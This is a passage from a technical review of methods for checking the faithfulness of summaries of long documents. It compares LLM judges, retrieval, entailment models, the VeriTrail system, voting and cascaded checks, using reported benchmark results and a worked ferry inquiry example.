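| DeepSeek-v3 | −0.020 | −0.050 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | −0.065 | −0.055 | −0.030 | −0.010 |

With the instruction, Claude gave eight more correct verdicts out of 100 at 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-r1 already reasons before answering, so the instruction may only have hindered it. DeepSeek-v3 became even less likely to flag an unfaithful summary.

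The comparison may also mix two changes, adding step-by-step reasoning and moving the summary. *LongNovel* prints an English step-by-step prompt that puts the summary before the novel, while the standard prompt puts it after. This could be an error in the appendix, since the Chinese version of the step-by-step prompt puts the summary after the novel. If the experiment used the English prompt as printed, the summary's position may have hidden some of the benefit of reasoning.

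Evidence from other tasks is more favourable to step-by-step reasoning and extra guidance, at least for strong models. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long online discussions, step-by-step reasoning raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 60.0 to 66.7 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 51.3 to 61.2, but lowered that of the smaller GPT-OSS-120B from 42.0 to 39.9. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that when models judged quality and security, extra guidance in the prompt, such as worked examples, helped most models with at least 14 billion parameters but didn't help most smaller ones. Neither study tested faithfulness to a book, so anyone setting up a judge should try prompts with and without these additions on a sample with known errors.

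### Splitting the summary and narrowing the source

The retrieval system in *LongNovel* rereads the entire novel before it rejects a piece of the summary. With GPT-5.2-chat, retrieval raised the score from 0.810 to 0.830 at 64,000 tokens and from 0.740 to 0.750 at 100,000. With DeepSeek-v3, it lowered the score from 0.680 to 0.510 and from 0.670 to 0.500 at the same lengths.

DeepSeek-v3's failure came from false alarms. At 100,000 tokens the system caught 92 percent of the unfaithful summaries but passed only 8 percent of the faithful ones. It cuts the summary into pieces of about 75 characters, extended to whole sentences, and a summary passes only if every piece does. If the judge wrongly rejects a share *f* of faithful pieces, independently of one another, a faithful summary with *M* pieces passes with probability

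(1 − *f*)ᴹ.

For a summary with 20 pieces, a pass rate of 8 percent corresponds to an *f* of about 12 percent. GPT-5.2-chat passed 68 percent of the faithful summaries, which corresponds to an *f* of about 2 percent. Splitting a faithful summary gives it more chances to fail, so larger pieces should help, as they did for DeepSeek-v3. Entailment models have the opposite problem, because splitting the source gives a fabrication more chances to pass.

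This result is less bad than it looks if the reviewer gets a list of flagged claims, because a false alarm then adds one item to the list and doesn't cause the whole summary to be rejected. A judge that wrongly rejects 2 percent of faithful claims would produce an average of 0.4 false alarms in a summary of 20 faithful claims.

Unlike a search for the best five passages, this form of retrieval uses a window that covers about 59,000 of 100,000 tokens and moves only forwards through the novel as the summary proceeds. That suits a plot summary better than a summary of an inquiry report, which may describe the same night in five different chapters. Checking 20 pieces against 59,000 tokens each also takes about 1.2 million tokens in total, compared with 100,000 for judging the whole summary at once.

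The retrieval prompt adds a rule that a summary counts as faithful if it repeats something the early part of a story presents as true, even if a later chapter overturns it. This is defensible for a novel with a twist, but it would be dangerous for an inquiry report that quotes a manager's account in chapter 3 and rejects it in chapter 9. A prompt for such documents should tell the judge to follow the report's final findings.

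### Fine-tuning and voting

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, made the largest difference for small models. *LongNovel* fine-tuned several of them on 5,354 labelled summaries of sources of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. On sources of 100,000 tokens, longer than any used in the fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.480 to 0.760 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.580 to 0.720. Qwen3-8B thus matched GPT-5.2-chat at that length, and an organisation could run it on its own computers, but it still missed 46 percent of the unfaithful summaries.

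The gain may not carry over to natural errors. When *LongNovel* trained Qwen3-8B without the human-written summaries and their altered versions, the model's balanced accuracy at 16,000 tokens was 0.577, compared with 0.773 after full training. Nearly half of the unfaithful test summaries at that length contain planted errors, made with the same method as those in the training data. The fully trained model may therefore have learned to recognise this kind of error more than to compare a summary with its source. At 100,000 tokens, where planted errors are less common, the model trained without those summaries reached 0.710, much closer to the fully trained model.

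Voting among three judges gave no significant gain. A majority vote of DeepSeek-v4-flash, GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.830 at 64,000 tokens, the same as DeepSeek-v4-flash alone. At 100,000 tokens, the majority vote scored 0.820 and DeepSeek-v4-flash alone scored 0.830, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.83).

A majority helps if the judges are about equally good and make different mistakes. If each is right with probability *p*, independently, the majority is right with probability

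3*p*² − 2*p*³,

so three judges at 0.75 would reach 0.84. Here one judge was clearly better than the other two, which could outvote it. Even with fully independent mistakes, the recall figures for these three judges at 100,000 tokens imply a balanced accuracy of only about 0.84. For an older trio of DeepSeek-v3, DeepSeek-r1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 0.72, but the actual result was 0.68. The shortfall would fit two related models that miss the same errors.

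Adding a second judge to review the first doesn't look promising either. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found such second-level judges "largely ineffective". Money therefore seems better spent on one strong judge than on two weaker ones to vote alongside it.

### How judges go wrong

*LongNovel* describes several kinds of failure in the judges' replies, some of them plain misreadings. In one novel, an emperor leads 40,000 men against a rebellion after a general has left for a different war with 70,000. The summary gave the emperor 70,000, and DeepSeek-v4-flash scored it 5 out of 5 because both numbers are in the text. In another case, a summary gave one character's magical talent to another, and Qwen3-32B found a perfect match. These are distortions like the one in claim C, and judges miss them for much the same reason that a name search does.

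Judges also reject faithful statements. InternLM2.5-20B rejected the statement that two children came from an orphanage, although they explain in the novel why they ran away from it. *LongNovel* attributes some of these errors to difficulty in matching a general description to a series of specific actions. Most sentences in a book summary are general descriptions of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged harmless rewording and classed the phrase "eldest brother" as a numerical error, while confirming that the man was the eldest brother.

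Other replies contradict themselves. GLM-4-9B "corrected" several sentences to wording identical to the original. Qwen3-8B reported that a summary contained an invented event and then gave the summary a 3, which counts as faithful. Some models repeated a phrase until they ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a 100,000-token novel, once wrote a plot synopsis instead of a verdict.

A program can catch many of the contradictory and malformed replies without reading the source. It can reject a reply that has no valid label, offers a correction identical to the original, or gives a passing score while naming an error, and then ask the judge again. It can also catch invented quotations by searching the source for any passage the judge quotes. If there is still no valid reply, the claim should go to a person. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* warns that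 some models refuse harmful material and that content filters block it, so claims from case files about violence or abuse may get no valid reply. A program that counts a missing reply as a pass would approve those claims unchecked.

Misreadings are harder to deal with because the reply looks normal. Asking the model to quote the passage that supports each detail also helps here, since a reviewer who saw a quotation about 70,000 men leaving for another war would notice the mistake at once.

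### Where the evidence is in the source

In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's verdict depends on where the evidence appears in the source. They took sources made up of several documents or sections, put the ones most similar to the summary at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and had GPT-4o judge the summary against each version. Only the order changed, so a reliable judge should have given the same verdicts.

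| Test set | Original order | Most relevant first | In the middle | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArXiv | 0.576 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.570 |
| ChemSumm | 0.634 | 0.616 | 0.574 | 0.597 |
| PubMed | 0.801 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| MultiNews | 0.522 | 0.600 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.574 | 0.550 | 0.554 | 0.565 |

Changing the position of the relevant text changed balanced accuracy by up to 0.078. That largest change was on MultiNews, which has only 90 summaries, so much of it could be noise. Wan and colleagues report no clear pattern across the test sets. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.633 with the relevant text first, 0.617 with it in the middle and 0.631 with it last, which suggests a slight disadvantage for the middle.

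Their longest sources average 7,600 words, about a twelfth of the length of the inquiry report, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The effect could be larger in a book or smaller with a current judge. Another reason to take it seriously is that Wan and colleagues also found that models often summarise the middle of a source less faithfully than its beginning and end. If judges share this weakness, they are least reliable on the pages where the summariser makes the most mistakes.

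Wan and colleagues recommend judging the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. Across their eight datasets, balanced accuracy was slightly lower than when judging against the whole source at once (0.633 versus 0.641), but the order of the documents no longer mattered. This is a sensible choice for a few news articles. With a book, keeping the highest score among hundreds of chunks brings back the problem of false support, and a claim like E still depends on two distant chapters. For the inquiry report, a reasonable compromise would be to judge each claim against a few long, overlapping parts and also against the whole. A person could then check the claims on which the two results disagree.

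### What the judge already knows

Claim D, that Bergen is Norway's second-largest city, is true but absent from the inquiry report. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a test from claims much like this one. They took correct summaries of news articles and added a short description to a name. In their example, a woman is in custody in Belfast, which is described either as "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, or as "a city in America", which is false. The judge had to classify 1,336 summaries as containing a true addition, a false addition or no addition, with roughly equal numbers of each.

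GPT-4o's average F1 over the three groups was 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. It had the most difficulty with the true additions, and step-by-step reasoning made it more likely to label them faithful. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of the errors it made with the step-by-step prompt. In 19 of them it reported no hallucination, because it relied on knowledge from its training or treated the added detail as if it came from the article. In nine others it labelled a true addition false, which would do no harm here because the claim would still be flagged. Larger models weren't reliably better.

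The prompt asked the model to judge both whether the article supported the summary and whether the summary was true, which may have encouraged it to confuse the two. When separate steps retrieved evidence from the article and from an outside source of facts, GPT-4o corrected 9 or 11 of the 19 errors, depending on the method. Retrieving evidence from the article is enough to check only faithfulness.

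The wording of the instruction still affects newer judges. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two instructions on 900 short answers to factual questions. One told the judge to flag anything that the reference answer didn't support, and the other told it to flag only contradictions and false statements. The seven judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the second instruction brought the verdicts closer to human labels of factual correctness, mainly by removing flags on true details that the reference answer didn't include. The size of this effect didn't depend on the judge's strength alone.

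They wanted true additions to pass, but a faithfulness check should flag them. A prompt that asks whether a summary is "accurate" or "correct" can therefore lead the judge to pass D. A better prompt asks whether the source supports every part of the claim, states that being true in the world doesn't count as support, and requires a supporting passage from the source for each detail. For D, the judge can quote a line about the ferry leaving Bergen, but it won't find one about the city's rank.

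A judge's prior knowledge can cause more errors when the book is famous. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that models write from the full text of a book with summaries they write from memory alone, which shows how much of a well-known plot a model may already have memorized. A judge with this knowledge could accept a scene that exists only in a film adaptation. About half of the *LongNovel* test set comes from English books that may be very familiar to the judges, including *Sense and Sensibility* and *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, so its results may overstate how well the judges read.

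As with planted errors, running the judge without the source would show how much it relies on memory. Memory should matter less for the inquiry into a recent ferry accident, although general knowledge about ports, ships and regulations can still make an unsupported detail look familiar.

### Explanations that follow the verdict

A judge's explanation can persuade a reviewer without being the real reason for the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, call this rationalisation bias. They gave five small open-weight judges two paraphrases of the same summary and asked which was better. They then added labels attributing one to a language model and the other to a traditional program. The labels should have made no difference, because the texts stayed the same.

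In one test, the judges first saw swapped labels and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdict in 76 to 85 percent of cases. When told to compare accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, they still changed it in 76 to 82 percent. A procedure called Proof-Before-Preference lowered the rate to between 5 and 22 percent. The judge first writes notes with quotations, without giving a verdict. It can't change the notes afterwards and must base its scores and final choice on them alone.

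Adding redundant text to one of the summaries also swayed some verdicts. In tests by Tapwal and colleagues, up to 11 percent of verdicts moved towards the longer summary with the ordinary prompt, up to 14 percent with the list of criteria, and no more than 2 percent with Proof-Before-Preference. The list of criteria on its own therefore made the problem slightly worse, perhaps because it gave the judge more points on which to praise the longer text.

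Part of the improvement arises simply because judges using Proof-Before-Preference declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of cases where the summaries were equivalent, which left few verdicts that a label could change. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the documents had at most 1,200 tokens, and the study reports no confidence intervals. Choosing the better of two summaries is also a different task from finding a fabrication, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how a strong judge would perform when reading an inquiry report.

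The precautions take little effort, so they are worth adopting anyway. The prompt shouldn't name the model that wrote the summary or mention that another detector has flagged the claim. Such a hint, like the one RT4CHART passes to its second reading, may bias the judge towards agreeing. The judge should quote the passages closest to the claim before giving its verdict.

For claim C, the judge would quote the line in which the manager gives the order, and a reviewer could confirm it in seconds. For claim B, no passage describes a refusal, so the judge can only quote the places where Osei discusses sailing. The reviewer can check those passages but has to trust that the judge didn't miss a relevant one.

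## The methods compared on whole books and large news collections

Most of the results so far come from sources much shorter than the inquiry report, or from tests of one kind of method. Two studies compared several methods on the same claims about whole books. In 2024, Kim and colleagues found that retrieval failed and that a model reading the entire book did best. A year later, Metropolitansky and Larson found that retrieval beat reading the entire book, and that their own system, VeriTrail, beat both.

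### Automatic raters for *FABLES*

Kim and colleagues used seven of the *FABLES* books, each shorter than 125,000 tokens, with 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims in total. They gave a judge one claim at a time and asked, in a short prompt, whether it was true or false based on the context provided. The context was either empty, the passages that human readers had quoted as evidence, five passages found by BM25, or the entire book.

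| Context | Judge | F1, faithful | F1, unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Readers' quotations | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| BM25, five passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Entire book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Entire book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 |

Without any context, the judge did no better on the unfaithful label than a program that flagged every claim, which would have an F1 of 0.174. When given the readers' quotations as evidence, the judge rejected many faithful claims for lack of context, because the quotations are short and full of pronouns. With BM25, a search that found no support could mean either that the claim was unfaithful or that the search had missed the relevant passage. The judge using BM25 rejected about a third of the faithful claims, averaged over the seven books.

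Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and raised 31 false alarms, for a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.57. GPT-4 Turbo, which also read the entire book, caught 28 and raised 48 false alarms. It missed 24 of the 28 unfaithful claims that Claude missed. If their mistakes had been independent, it would have missed only about 17 of those, so using both models would have helped less than their separate results suggest. Three quarters of the claims Claude missed required indirect reasoning over several parts of the book.

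Having Claude read the entire book for every claim cost about $1,070 in total, or $1.48 per claim, nearly as much as the $1.65 for human labels. Kim and colleagues concluded that retrieving passages and then checking claims against them "completely fails" for book summaries, and that even their best rater was too unreliable to use.

### How VeriTrail works

Software often summarises a long document by summarising each chunk and then merging the summaries until one remains, as was done for *FABLES*. Each step can introduce an error that later steps copy. But the steps also produce intermediate texts, which VeriTrail uses to trace each claim back to the source. It needs all of these texts and a record of which ones the model used to write each new text.

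VeriTrail checks one claim at a time, beginning with the texts the model used to write the final summary. It splits these texts into numbered sentences. A language model then reads up to 40 sentences per prompt and returns the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. The program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence and looks up the rest, so the model can't invent a quotation.

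In a second step, a language model decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim, doesn't fully support it, or is inconclusive. If the first step found no evidence, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported". When the evidence comes from the source, the model reads the whole chunk, because a sentence such as "He refused" is unclear on its own. When it comes from an intermediate text, the model reads only the first step's summary of the selected sentences.

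That summary can still omit important details. In one case, a document reported a fall in Nike's clothing sales under the heading "North America". The model selected the right sentence but not the heading, so the evidence mentioned only "a region" and VeriTrail rejected a faithful claim.

After each verdict, VeriTrail goes one step further back. If the claim had support or the evidence was inconclusive, it checks the inputs of only the texts that supplied evidence. If the claim lacked support, it checks the inputs of every text it just examined. It stops when it has no earlier texts left to check or after *q* negative verdicts in a row, where the user chooses *q*.

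Suppose a model split the ferry inquiry report into 66 chunks, summarized each one, and merged the summaries into three longer ones, each covering 22 chunks. While merging, it confused the manager with Lindqvist. VeriTrail would check claim C, "Engineer Lindqvist ordered Osei to sail", as follows.

| Round | Texts checked | Evidence selected | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The three merged summaries | "Lindqvist ordered Osei to sail", from the second | Supported |
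| 2 | The 22 chunk summaries behind the second | "A manager ordered Osei to sail" | Not supported |
| 3 | The 22 chunks behind those | The manager's order | Not supported |

With *q* = 1, VeriTrail stops after round 2. With *q* = 2 or 3, it also checks the inquiry report itself.

To locate the error, VeriTrail finds the last round that supported the claim and the texts that supplied the evidence in that round. Here, the evidence came from the second merged summary, so the error arose when the model wrote that summary. If every round was negative, the error arose in the final summary. VeriTrail can't locate an error if no earlier round supported the claim and at least one was inconclusive.

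The intermediate texts also make it easier to show that something is absent from the source. Suppose Inspector Marsh first appears in the summary of chunk 12. The model wrote that summary from chunk 12 alone, so if she isn't in those 2,000 tokens, the model invented her there. VeriTrail doesn't need to check the other 118,000 tokens. This shortcut could produce a false alarm if the detail appears in another chunk, but that should be rare for an invented person.

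### The books and the news articles

No existing dataset included the intermediate texts, so Metropolitansky and Larson made two. For FABLES+, they generated new summaries of 22 of the *FABLES* books, which average 118,000 tokens, and kept every intermediate text. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote half of the summaries and GPT-4 the other half. Claimify, their claim extractor, produced 734 claims.

About 48 percent of the claims repeated information that readers had already judged faithful for *FABLES*, so those claims kept that label. The researchers labelled the rest themselves and do not report how often their labels agreed. In total, 14 percent of the claims, or about 103, were not fully supported.

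The second dataset, DiverseSumm+, tests answers to questions instead of summaries. It contains 1,479 news articles totalling 1.19 million tokens, about ten times the length of the inquiry report. The GraphRAG system extracted people, organisations and other entities from the articles, along with the relationships between them. It grouped related entities, wrote a report on each group, and used the reports to answer 20 questions. Each answer was based on about 114,000 texts, including chunks of the articles, and the answers yielded 560 claims in total.

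Four hired annotators and one of the researchers labelled these claims. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). It rose to 0.68 on claims where no annotator reported being unsure. Some of the apparent mistakes on the news data may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

### Results on the books

VeriTrail was compared with three entailment models, a retrieval method, and two language models that read the whole source. AlignScore and MiniCheck again used the score of the best chunk, and MiniCheck's chunks were far larger. The third entailment model, INFUSE, gathers the sentences most closely related to a claim and tests the claim against them together. The retrieval method and VeriTrail both used GPT-4o. The retrieval method gave it the 15 chunks whose embeddings were closest to the claim.

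The percentages published for the books imply that the scores cover 96 unfaithful claims and about 609 faithful ones, and the counts in the table come from those percentages. The comparison left out any claim for which at least one method gave an inconclusive result.

| Method | Errors caught, of 96 | False alarms, of 609 | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
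| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 83 | 105 | 0.865 | 0.441 | 0.846 |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 68 | 22 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 0.836 |
| Retrieval with GPT-4o | 67 | 102 | 0.698 | 0.396 | 0.765 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 58 | 136 | 0.604 | 0.299 | 0.690 |
| AlignScore | 59 | 161 | 0.615 | 0.268 | 0.675 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, entire book | 30 | 59 | 0.312 | 0.337 | 0.608 |
| INFUSE | 79 | 386 | 0.823 | 0.170 | 0.595 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, entire book | 17 | 8 | 0.177 | 0.680 | 0.582 |

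VeriTrail with *q* = 3 caught only one more error than retrieval, but it raised about a fifth as many false alarms. If retrieval misses the evidence for a faithful claim, it can't look again, whereas VeriTrail can look again each time it goes back a step. For the books, VeriTrail needs at most three rounds, so with *q* = 3 it always checks the book before rejecting a claim. With *q* = 1 it can reject a claim without checking the book at all, which explains most of the extra false alarms.

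The two entailment models that used fixed chunks made mistakes in both directions. AlignScore found false support for 37 of the 96 unfaithful claims. It splits a book of this length into a few hundred chunks, so if mistakes were independent, its error rate would be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent per chunk. MiniCheck found false support for 38 with only about four chunks per book, which corresponds to 12 percent per chunk under the same assumption. Larger chunks meant fewer comparisons but a much higher error rate in each, so the overall risk of false support was about the same. Both models also rejected more than a fifth of the faithful claims.

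GPT-4.1 Mini had high precision because it flagged only 25 claims. It accepted more than four fifths of the unfaithful claims, so someone relying on it would have thought a summary with many errors was mostly accurate.

### Results on the news articles

| Method | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 0.898 | 0.551 | 0.830 |
| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 0.559 | 0.845 | 0.763 |
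| Retrieval with GPT-4o | 0.575 | 0.664 | 0.740 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 0.433 | 0.753 | 0.694 |
| AlignScore | 0.551 | 0.376 | 0.627 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, most articles | 0.291 | 0.607 | 0.615 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all articles | 0.701 | 0.294 | 0.576 |
| INFUSE | 1.000 | 0.246 | 0.501 |

On the news data, *q* = 1 was clearly better. With *q* = 3, VeriTrail missed 44 percent of the unfaithful claims. In a test on part of the data, recall fell from 0.89 with *q* = 1 to 0.46 with *q* = 5. One likely reason is that each negative verdict widens the search, and each additional text could wrongly appear to support the claim. VeriTrail checked about 340 texts per claim with *q* = 1 and over 1,100 with *q* = 3. On the books, the share of texts checked rose only from 38 to 47 percent. The best value of *q* therefore depends on the collection, and a user would need some labelled claims to choose it.

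Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90 percent of the faithful claims about books but only 45 percent of those about the news, where it had to search ten times as much text. GPT-4.1 Mini couldn't fit all the news articles into its input, so for each claim it received a random selection of the articles, typically about 80 percent.

### Why retrieval beat reading the whole text

The two studies gave their judges very different amounts of text. Kim and colleagues' BM25 passages made up about 1 percent of a book, while Metropolitansky and Larson supplied 15 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, or about a quarter of a book. A quarter of a book is much more likely to include an important scene and the surrounding pages that show who "he" refers to. Kim and colleagues also found that longer passages improved their results, although reading the entire book still worked better. Embeddings probably helped too, because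 they can match paraphrases that BM25 misses.

The two studies also used different judges. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge both the retrieved passages and the entire book, so their comparison isolates the effect of the context. In the later study, GPT-4o with retrieved chunks beat Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model, with entire books. That result doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have done with the entire book.

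Claude 3 Opus, reading whole books, had an F1 of 0.58 on unfaithful claims, compared with 0.32 for Gemini and 0.28 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Retrieval with GPT-4o scored 0.51. The claims were not the same, and Claude's test was easier in one respect because it left out partly supported claims, which VeriTrail's developers count as unfaithful. Still, the gap suggests that the choice of model mattered a great deal.

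The poor results of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini are weak evidence against giving the whole source to a strong current model, given more recent results. *LongNovel* found a balanced accuracy of 0.83 for DeepSeek-v4-flash when it read 100,000 tokens of a novel, though it judged whole summaries instead of single claims. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) tested whether a judge could find contradictions planted in machine-written stories. With a weaker judge, recall fell from 93 percent at lengths of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53 percent at 50,000 to 100,000, but the judge in the main experiments didn't show this drop. This task differs from checking a summary, but both require remembering a detail from tens of thousands of words earlier.

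### How far to trust the comparison

Metropolitansky and Larson gave the competing methods an advantage by choosing their settings on the test data. They tried 75 combinations of settings for AlignScore on each dataset and eight chunk counts for retrieval, then reported the best results. Nobody knows the best settings for a new book in advance, so these methods would probably do somewhat worse on one. VeriTrail has a smaller advantage of the same kind, since a reader who sees the results for both values of *q* can pick the better one for each dataset.

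With only 96 unfaithful claims, small differences in recall mean little. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for VeriTrail's recall at *q* = 3 is 0.61 to 0.79, which includes retrieval's recall and, only just, AlignScore's. The interval for VeriTrail's precision is 0.66 to 0.83, far above retrieval's 0.40. The true uncertainty is larger because claims about the same book aren't independent, but the difference in false alarms is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

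The gap is smaller when measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. On the books, VeriTrail scored between 0.85 and 0.88, depending on the settings, compared with 0.81 for retrieval with GPT-4o and 0.79 for MiniCheck, a much smaller model. AlignScore scored 0.57, barely above chance.

Precision would also be lower with a better summariser. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are old models, and about one claim in seven in their summaries was unfaithful. If only one claim in twenty were unfaithful and VeriTrail's two recalls stayed the same, its precision at *q* = 3 would fall from 0.76 to 0.51. At *q* = 1 it would fall from 0.44 to 0.21, or almost four false alarms for every error it caught.

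The comparison doesn't include a question-based method or a simple name search, so it can't show whether either would have caught errors the others missed. It also doesn't separate fabrications from distortions, so a recall of 0.71 could mean that VeriTrail catches nearly every invented person and half of the swapped roles, or half of the invented people and nearly every swapped role.

The prompt also had a large effect. VeriTrail's long verdict prompt defines what counts as support and makes the model quote and weigh the evidence before it decides. On six of the books, replacing it with the short true-or-false prompt from *FABLES* lowered recall from 0.81 to 0.56, with almost no change in precision. The short prompt hurt the retrieval method in the same way. GPT-4.1 Mini did slightly better with the short prompt, but still caught only 28 percent of the unfaithful claims.

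### Which part of VeriTrail helps

Unlike retrieval, VeriTrail works through the intermediate texts and selects evidence with a language model instead of by comparing embeddings. To measure the effects of these two differences separately, Metropolitansky and Larson built a hybrid that works through the intermediate texts but selects evidence with embeddings. The table shows the results for six books, with *q* = 1 and 15 texts retrieved at a time. Macro F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels.

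| Method | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail | 0.839 | 0.382 | 0.805 | 0.692 |
| Hybrid | 0.839 | 0.299 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Retrieval | 0.645 | 0.364 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

They conclude that for books the gain comes mainly from having a language model select the evidence, because the hybrid has a lower macro F1 than plain retrieval. But the hybrid had higher balanced accuracy than retrieval with 5, 15 and 25 texts, which suggests that the intermediate texts helped as well. Neither conclusion is secure, because this test had only 31 unfaithful claims. On the news articles, both the language model's selection and the intermediate texts clearly helped.

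The experiment leaves out the fourth combination, in which a language model selects evidence directly from the source. This would be the most useful one for someone who receives a summary without its intermediate texts, or whose summary came from a model that read the whole document at once. VeriTrail can run this way, with a single round. Checking each claim against the inquiry report's 4,800 sentences would take 120 prompts of 40 sentences each.

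Larger prompts would reduce the number of calls. The developers tried limits from 20 to 320 sentences per prompt, and balanced accuracy on the six books stayed between 0.78 and 0.82, with no steady trend. Catching or missing one more error changes balanced accuracy by about 0.016, so most of these differences could be chance. For a book, prompts of 160 sentences seem reasonable.

### Errors that VeriTrail makes

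Metropolitansky and Larson examined 60 of VeriTrail's mistakes on each dataset. One of the two main reasons it passed unfaithful claims was that the model drew conclusions the evidence didn't justify. For example, one claim described a character as eager to reunite with "her husband Harry". The evidence showed that she was eager to see Harry, and the model inferred from this that they were married.

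In others, the model accepted a claim that was only partly supported. One claim stated that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, but the evidence covered only the member states. The model noted this but accepted the claim anyway.

On the news data, the model sometimes relied on outside knowledge. For example, it classified Alphabet and Oracle as "tech giants" when the articles didn't. This is the same mistake as accepting claim D because Bergen really is Norway's second-largest city.

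False alarms on the books often involved claims whose support was spread across many chapters. VeriTrail rejected the statement that the novel *Weyward* tells the "interconnected narratives" of three women because it found the three stories but not the scattered hints that connect them. Claim E depends on only two passages, so it should be easier to check if the language model selects both.

### Where the errors enter

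Of the errors VeriTrail correctly caught, the developers also counted how many it located at each step. They pooled the results from many versions of the system, with different models and settings.

| Step in summarising the books | Share of located errors |
| --- | --- |
| Summarising a chunk of the book | 20% |
| Merging the chunk summaries | 47% |
| Writing the final summary | 32% |

By this count, about four fifths of the errors arose when the model condensed its own summaries, not when it read the book. For the news answers, the largest share of errors, 41 percent, arose when the model wrote reports on groups of entities. If the pattern holds, a checker could find many of the errors in a book summary by comparing it with the chunk summaries, which are much shorter than the book. It would still miss the fifth or so that are already in the chunk summaries.

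The 47 percent figure is less certain than its published confidence interval of 42 to 53 percent suggests. That interval counts the verdicts of 13 versions of VeriTrail as separate observations, although they all concern the same small set of claims. Based on the distinct unfaithful claims, of which there are about 31, the interval would be closer to 30 to 65 percent. The accuracy of the locations is also unknown, because nobody labelled the intermediate texts by hand. If VeriTrail overlooks an invented event in a merged summary, for example, it can wrongly place the error in the final summary. The different versions largely agreed on where errors arose, but they could share the same bias.

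### Cost

| Method | Cost per claim, books | Cost per claim, news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, *q* = 3 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, *q* = 1 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail with Gemini 2.5 Flash, *q* = 1 | $0.09 | $0.14 |
| VeriTrail with DeepSeek-V3, *q* = 1 | $0.06 | $0.12 |
| Retrieval with GPT-4o, 15 chunks | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | $0.38 | $3.37 |
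| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | $0.06 | $0.54 |
| Human annotation | $1.65 | $2.41 |

At these prices, checking 20 claims about a book costs $24 with GPT-4o and *q* = 3, ten times as much as retrieval. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and *q* = 1, it costs $1.80, less than retrieval with GPT-4o, and on part of the data this cheaper version had a higher balanced accuracy than the competing methods. The price for human annotators on books assumes they had already read them. An annotator who had to read the inquiry report first would cost much more.

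Metropolitansky and Larson describe VeriTrail as a research system that isn't commercially available, but they have published the algorithm and prompts, so others can rebuild it. The intermediate texts it needs are harder to get. Summarising the document again would produce different ones, so whoever runs the summariser has to save them the first time.

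## Combining the checks and deciding what a person should read

Having a strong model read the whole inquiry report for every claim can cost hundreds of times as much as using a small entailment model, and a name search costs almost nothing. So it makes sense to use what engineers call a cascade, which runs the cheap checks on every claim and the expensive ones only on claims that remain unclear.

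For the ferry summary, the cascade would start with a name search, followed by an entailment model, an LLM judge and finally a person. The main design decision is which verdicts each stage can make final. A name search should flag claims but never clear them, because finding "Osei" in the source doesn't prove that a refusal happened. An entailment model can clear a claim that one passage plainly supports, but it shouldn't reject a claim just because every passage is neutral, as happens with E. The judge checks the remaining claims, and a person reads every claim that the judge rejects or can't decide. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) likewise recommends never counting undecided claims as supported.

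A name in the summary that has no match in the source should be checked again before it goes to a reviewer, because Akani and colleagues found that less than a third of unmatched names were invented. The judge can suggest which person in the source the name refers to and quote a line as evidence, and the program can confirm that the line exists. If the judge can't quote a line, the name goes to the reviewer.

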